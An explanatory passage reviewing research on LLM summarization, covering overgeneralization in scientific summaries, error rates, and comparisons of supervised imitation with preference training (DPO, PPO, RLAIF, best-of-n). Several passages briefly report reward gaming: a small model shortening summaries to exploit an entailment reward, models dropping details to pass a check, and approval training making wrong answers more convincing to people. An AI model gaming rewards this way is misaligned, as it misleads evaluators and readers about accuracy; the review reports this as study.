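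A summary can also go wrong by making a finding sound more general than it is. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for this error in model summaries. For example, a trial may find that a drug helped the particular patients it studied. A summary that drops this limit might say that "statins reduce cardiovascular events" (an example from Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025, *Generics in science communication*). A checker that looks for invented facts could easily accept this sentence, because the drug and the effect are both correct.

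Peters and Chin-Yee compared model summaries directly with human-written ones and found an odds ratio of 4.85 for broad generalizations (95 percent confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). This is not quite the same as "five times more likely", as news reports put it, because an odds ratio compares odds rather than probabilities. If 10 percent of human summaries overgeneralized, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that 35 percent of model summaries did, or three and a half times as many.

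Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* describes a study of 4,900 model summaries in which models asked to be accurate were twice as likely to overgeneralize as those asked for a simple summary. Newer models also tended to do worse than older ones, but all of the models came out before April 2025, so the trend may not have continued. PsyPost's *AI chatbots often misrepresent scientific studies and newer models may be worse* notes that the study tried only a few prompts and used mostly medical research. It also reports that experts wrote the human summaries, so the comparison may not apply to summaries for the general public.

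Peters and colleagues note that researchers often make such unqualified statements about their own findings and that models frequently adopt the same style. A general request for accuracy may do little to change this. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* gave its models more specific instructions for scientific papers, such as to write "the authors suggest" rather than "the study proves". Across its five datasets, detailed instructions made the models more competitive on faithfulness than a one-sentence prompt did, but the study did not measure overgeneralization separately.

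### Current error rates

No single error rate describes current models, because the result depends heavily on the checker. In the conversation study, 3.6 percent of GPT-5's claims were unsupported. The newer GPT-5.4 scored only 0.75 to 0.79 on the source-only check in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, which would mean that more than a fifth of its claims were unsupported. The EU's official summaries scored 0.85 on the same check. Official summaries are unlikely to contain 15 percent unsupported claims, so the checking programs probably reject many correct ones. Their scores are more useful for comparing summaries than as error rates.

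Even a low error rate per claim can affect many summaries. The models in the conversation study made about 22 claims per summary. If 3.6 percent of claims were unsupported and errors were independent, 55 percent of summaries that long would contain at least one unsupported claim. Errors probably cluster in difficult conversations, so the real share is likely lower. GPT-5's error rate was 1.8 percent for meetings but 6.9 percent for everyday chats, which are much shorter but more informal.

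Models that reason before answering do not avoid these errors. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B included 69 percent of key facts, compared with 60 percent for the ordinary version, but its share of supported claims fell from 95.3 to 93.9 percent. Zhou and colleagues also found that reasoning improved the choice of content but not its accuracy in several other models.

The remaining errors can be very hard to notice. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* demonstrates this with abstracts of the paper itself written by its five models, which contained eight errors in total and at least one each. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that the study used eight linguistic measures instead of seven and named the wrong statistic for agreement between raters. GPT-5.4 wrote that Claude had come closest to the human references, but the paper reports that GPT had. These sentences are all fluent and plausible, so a reader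 would have to check the relevant passage to find the mistake.

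## What imitation supplied and what feedback added

Models trained on feedback usually differ from supervised ones in several ways at once, so a higher win rate does not show which difference improved the summaries. Comparisons often mix these differences:

- data quality: the references may be careless or careful, and the preferences may come from hurried or trained raters
- training objective: imitation only makes the given text more probable, while preference training also makes rejected text less probable
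- source of the summaries: the model may learn from a fixed collection or from summaries it writes during training

OpenAI's 2020 experiment changed several things at once. Its smaller model trained with feedback outperformed a supervised model ten times its size, but the team had no supervised model trained on summaries that cost as much to collect as the feedback. Later studies changed fewer things at a time.

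### Choosing among a model's own summaries

Suppose 30 percent of the references in a dataset contain an unsupported claim. A model that imitates them perfectly will put such a claim in 30 percent of its summaries, no matter how many references it learns from. Suppose a checker is then added that catches 80 percent of the summaries with unsupported claims and wrongly rejects 10 percent of the faithful ones. Whenever it rejects a summary, the model writes another.

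| Of 100 summaries | Written | Pass the check |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 30 | 6 |
| Faithful | 70 | 63 |

Only 6 of the 69 summaries that pass (8.7 percent) are unsupported. The model has not changed, and nobody has written a better reference.

Researchers could also use the checker to remove bad references before training. A model that imitated the remaining references perfectly would make unsupported claims in 8.7 percent of its summaries too. Real models imitate imperfectly, so the two methods can give very different results.

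A selector can choose only among summaries the model already produces. The example assumes that the risk is 30 percent for every article. If the model instead always made an unsupported claim about three articles in ten and never about the others, writing more summaries of those three would not help. Reinforcement learning is less limited because it makes the better summaries more probable and then samples again. But the model still has to write some good summaries at the start, which is one reason training usually begins with imitation. *Beyond Overlap Metrics* (2026), for example, first fine-tunes models on reference summaries of dialogues, then trains them on the relative rewards of their own summaries.

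Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on TL;DR references and trained a reward model on OpenAI's comparisons. They used the reward model to pick the best of 16 summaries by the supervised model and, separately, to train that model with reinforcement learning. GPT-4 judged the results against the references. Best-of-16 did best, followed by reinforcement learning and then the supervised model, on both Reddit posts and CNN/DailyMail articles. Picking the best of 16 samples can make a summary at most 16 times as probable, so the supervised model must already have been writing better summaries fairly often.

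### Better references or a better objective?

This result supports the view that imitation supplied most of the skill. Plain GPT-3 could write good news summaries after seeing five examples, and instruction tuning improved summaries more than a 500-fold increase in size did. If the remaining problem is that many references are poor, better references might achieve much of what feedback does.

The case for feedback is that people can often recognize a better summary without being able to write it, and that rejected summaries show a model what to avoid. Comparing two summaries is also usually quicker than writing one. But detailed feedback can be expensive. *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback* (Song, Yun and colleagues, 2024) cites a project that spent over $30,000 on detailed human feedback for 2,025 summaries, or about $15 each. Wang and colleagues had paid about $6 for each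 reference they commissioned.

Song and colleagues therefore had a model write the feedback. They collected 14,000 documents, including news articles, medical papers and meetings, and had 13 models summarize them. Llama 3 70B then checked each summary for faithfulness, completeness and conciseness, using measures similar to those in Zhou and colleagues' study of conversations. They used the resulting scores to train the smaller Llama 3 8B, which was already instruction-tuned, in several ways. Supervised training used either the datasets' references or the highest-scoring model-written summaries. Direct preference optimization (DPO) used pairs consisting of a good summary and a worse one. The last column of the table shows how much new wording the summaries contained.

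| Training of Llama 3 8B | Faithful | Complete | Concise | New wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 86 | 58 | 45 | 70 |
| Supervised, dataset references | 77 | 50 | 67 | 52 |
| Supervised, best model summaries | 89 | 55 | 57 | 59 |
| DPO, 13,000 pairs | 91 | 61 | 59 | – |
| DPO, 92,000 pairs | 93 | 61 | 66 | 69 |

Replacing the references with better summaries raised faithfulness by 12 points without changing the objective. Moving from that setup to DPO with 92,000 pairs added only about four more. Data quality thus explains most of the difference in faithfulness between ordinary supervised training and DPO, but only about half the difference in completeness.

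The largest DPO run had far more data than the supervised runs, which used one summary per document. The DPO run with 13,000 pairs is a fairer comparison, and it still beat supervised training on the best summaries in all three main qualities. The model being trained was not one of the 13 that wrote the summaries, so this advantage did not come from learning from its own outputs. Song and colleagues also note that supervised training made the model copy more, and they suggest that supervised training suffers because the model is shown only one acceptable summary of each document.

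Llama 3 70B both wrote the feedback and graded the results, which may have favored models trained on its judgments. But human raters also found that DPO improved the original model, with faithfulness rising from 90 to 98 percent and completeness from 64 to 70. They did not rate the supervised versions.

### What rejected summaries add

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* and tested it on TL;DR. They began with GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, after supervised fine-tuning on Reddit summaries. They trained one copy with DPO on OpenAI's comparisons and another with PPO. A third copy continued supervised training only on the summaries raters had preferred.

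GPT-4 chose the DPO model's summaries over the references about 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for PPO at its best setting. The copy trained only on the preferred summary from each pair was not significantly better than the original supervised model, so the gain from DPO must have depended on contrasting preferred summaries with rejected ones. A preferred summary may only be the better of two poor ones, so imitating it can teach a model little. The test does not show what happens with excellent demonstrations.

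DPO gives most weight to pairs that the model gets wrong. It uses the log ratio from the KL penalty, multiplied by β, as the model's own score for a summary. Each update raises the probability of the preferred summary and lowers that of the rejected one, multiplied by

weight = σ(score of rejected summary − score of preferred summary)

The weight is 0.88 if the rejected summary is two points ahead and 0.12 if the preferred summary is two points ahead, so the model learns little from a pair it already ranks correctly. Without this weight, training could make the model's text degenerate, because lowering the probability of bad summaries does not by itself determine what replaces them.

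*Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) tests negative examples more directly. It first trained models only on faithful summaries of dialogues, then also used unfaithful examples and penalized the models for giving them high probability. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the best of three methods raised one automatic faithfulness score slightly, from 0.868 to 0.896. Another metric worsened slightly, but the researchers suspect that it is unsuitable for models trained this way.

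Human judgments in Rafailov and colleagues' study suggest that preference training helped less than GPT-4's judgments imply. Human raters chose the supervised model's summary over PPO's 43 percent of the time, while GPT-4 did so 32 percent of the time with one prompt and 27 percent with another. With 122 human judgments, the margin of error is about nine points, so PPO's lead could be chance. In 272 judgments comparing DPO with PPO, the raters preferred DPO 58 percent of the time. In *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025), GPT-4 preferred PPO to supervised models 68 to 70 percent of the time on TL;DR. Human raters might have found a smaller difference there too.

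### The same check on references and on samples

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, tested something very close to the example of the 30 percent. On XSum, they used an entailment model to estimate whether an article supports a summary. They fine-tuned the 11-billion-parameter version of T5 either on all the references or on only the 60 percent that passed this check. They also trained the all-references model further with reinforcement learning, using the same check as the reward and adding a KL penalty. Three raters then answered yes-or-no questions about 100 summaries from each version.

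| Summaries | Pass the check | Supported, according to raters | Salient | Concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, all references | 64% | 27% | 62% | 35% |
| Supervised, references that passed | 75% | 31% | 61% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning, stronger penalty | 83% | 39% | 71% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, weaker penalty | 95% | 57% | 78% | 61% |
| References | – | 24% | 63% | 30% |

The model trained on the filtered references passed the check only 75 percent of the time, although every reference it imitated had passed. Losing 40 percent of the training data does not explain this gap. When the researchers kept all the references, labeled each as passing or failing, and asked the model for the passing kind, only 72 percent of its summaries passed. Reinforcement learning used the same check much more effectively, probably because it acted on the model's own errors.

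Raters also found the summaries more salient and concise, so the model had not simply become vague. But it did learn to omit details. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries whose verdict changed during training with the stronger penalty, and 27 had lost a detail. One summary said that two people were arrested "on suspicion of manslaughter" after a boy died at a water park, and a later version omitted the reason for the arrest. In other cases, the model used safer wording, such as saying that two astronauts had "returned to Earth" rather than that they had landed in Florida. The smallest model they tried, with 220 million parameters, exploited the reward by writing summaries half as long as the references.

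Raters still judged, by majority vote, that 39 of the 100 summaries from the best version were unsupported. Most of these errors were small additions, such as a name, a number or a job title. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, although the article never mentioned his job. The entailment model had accepted most of the summaries with such additions, so the reward did not discourage them.

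Roit and colleagues also ran the check on the TL;DR summaries that OpenAI released from its 2020 feedback model. About 95 percent passed, compared with 94 percent of those from their own supervised T5. The two systems started from different models, and OpenAI's summaries were about a third longer, which gave them more room for errors. Still, the result fits the 2020 ratings, in which feedback improved coverage more than any other quality.

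### Learning from its own summaries

Reinforcement learning in Roit and colleagues' study changed both the objective and the source of the summaries, whereas *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) changed only the source. Swamy and colleagues used DPO to train Pythia models on OpenAI's TL;DR comparisons, and trained a reward model from the same starting point on the same comparisons. In another version, with all other settings unchanged, the summarizer wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO used the best and the worst as a new pair.

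Learning from its own summaries raised the model's win rate by 10 to 12 percentage points, with GPT-4o as the judge. The gain stayed about the same when the researchers used only part of the comparisons. This is puzzling, because those comparisons were the reward model's only source of information about people's preferences, and the new summaries added no human judgments. Swamy and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions both methods should end with the same model.

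They think this is because judging a summary is simpler than writing one. The comparisons may be enough to learn a fairly simple rule for good summaries, but not to learn directly which word should come next in every situation. Training on the model's own summaries then teaches it to write summaries that follow the rule. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the summarizer chose among the summarizer's samples almost as well as a reward model of the summarizer's size.

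If the theory is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this with two-word summaries, which are nearly as easy to write as to judge, and the gain was at most about one point. They also replaced the human preferences with ROUGE-L. To predict that score, a reward model would need the reference for every post, and a model with the reference could output it as its summary. In this test, using the model's own summaries gave no advantage. Two-word summaries may leave little room for any method to improve, but the ROUGE-L test did leave room, since further ordinary DPO training still raised the score slightly. Swamy and colleagues present their explanation only as the one with the least evidence against it.

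A model benefits from learning from its own summaries only if they are scored accurately. When Song and colleagues trained a reward model on their feedback and used it for PPO, the average score fell slightly below that of the original Llama 3 8B. They attribute this to the reward model, though PPO also used a different setup from DPO. On TL;DR, *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) got better summaries when it updated the reward model during training than when it left the reward model fixed. Imitation can also use a model's own outputs. In *Advancing Speech Summarization in Multi-modal LLMs with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model learned to match a teacher model's probabilities on text it had written itself. It sometimes produced repeated phrases or invented facts that the teacher scored highly, so the researchers added DPO with preferences from GPT-4.1.

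Reinforcement learning also makes a model's summaries less varied. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. After reinforcement learning, summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning than the supervised model's, while summaries of different posts were only slightly more alike. Raising the KL penalty lowered quality without restoring the variety. A reader who wants one good summary loses little, but a selector has fewer distinct summaries to choose from.

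Preference training did not clearly improve the ability to handle unfamiliar texts. The feedback model still summarized news better than the supervised one, but both declined by about the same amount from Reddit to news. Kirk and colleagues found a clearer advantage for reinforcement learning on a different task, following difficult instructions with several steps.

### Feedback from a model that learned by imitation

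Imitation and feedback are harder to tell apart if a language model can supply the preferences. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on TL;DR with preferences from either OpenAI's human raters or the largest PaLM 2. The larger model had been instruction-tuned but not trained with reinforcement learning. It compared each pair of summaries in both orders.

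Human raters preferred the model trained on human feedback to the supervised model 73 percent of the time, and the model trained on AI feedback to the supervised model 71 percent of the time. When they compared the two feedback models, each won half the time. When the AI model giving the feedback was only as large as the summarizer, raters still preferred the resulting model to the supervised one 68 percent of the time.

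The large model must therefore have learned a good deal about what people want from a summary by imitating text and following instructions. The supervised summarizer did not fully use such knowledge, and feedback brought more of it into the summaries. This approach still depends on human judgment, since people wrote the instruction data and the rating guidelines in the prompts. A model may also share the raters' weaknesses. Both feedback models wrote longer summaries than the supervised one, but they still beat it after a correction for length.

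The quality of the labeler matters too. When Song and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on its own single overall score for each summary, its faithfulness fell from 86 to 84 percent. Training it instead on single scores from Llama 3 70B raised its faithfulness to 88 percent, and training it on the larger model's detailed checks raised it to 93 percent.

### Does AI master what is easy to verify?

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, Jason Wei (2025) proposes that the ease of training AI to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". He adds that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. He counts a task as easy to verify if people agree on what a good solution is and if checks are fast, work on many solutions at once, closely track quality and can rank solutions.

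Summarization meets the most important of these conditions poorly. People often disagree about which summary is better, ROUGE is poor at separating similar systems, and a reward model learns its raters' mistakes. Language models became good at summarizing anyway, so summarization looks like a counterexample to Wei's claim if that claim is a prediction of which skills AI will acquire.

One reply is that Wei's claim is about training a model on a task where its output can be checked. Karpathy, another AI researcher, makes a similar argument about how much an AI can "practice" a task. GPT-3 had practiced predicting the next token, not summarizing against ROUGE. Next-token prediction meets all of Wei's conditions, since the correct token is known at once and the loss measures how close the model came. GPT-3's ability to summarize was a by-product of training on this easily verified task.

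With this reply, the claim still holds, but it is less useful for forecasting. A task that is hard to verify may still be learnable from text in which people do it, and Wei's conditions cannot be used to predict when that will happen. For example, models learned to write essays even though, as Wei notes, checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it.

The claim is better at explaining which errors remained after training. Training with Roit and colleagues' reward removed many of the errors their check could detect but left errors in job titles and numbers that the check accepted. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, training on human approval made wrong answers more convincing to people who had little time to check them. Checking for omissions also takes a lot of work.

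But errors can persist for reasons other than being hard to check. Some come from the reference summaries, as in XSum. Making an error easy to check may also not remove it. Wei suggests preparing an answer key in advance to make a task easier to verify, and a list of key facts does this for omissions. Song and colleagues included completeness in their feedback, yet DPO raised it by only three points, while conciseness rose by 21. When they trained on completeness alone, completeness rose by six points and faithfulness fell by two.

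Their test took its key facts from the reference summaries, so it may have penalized summaries that reasonably chose other facts. A computer can check a summary against a list of key facts in seconds, but people still have to agree on which facts to list.
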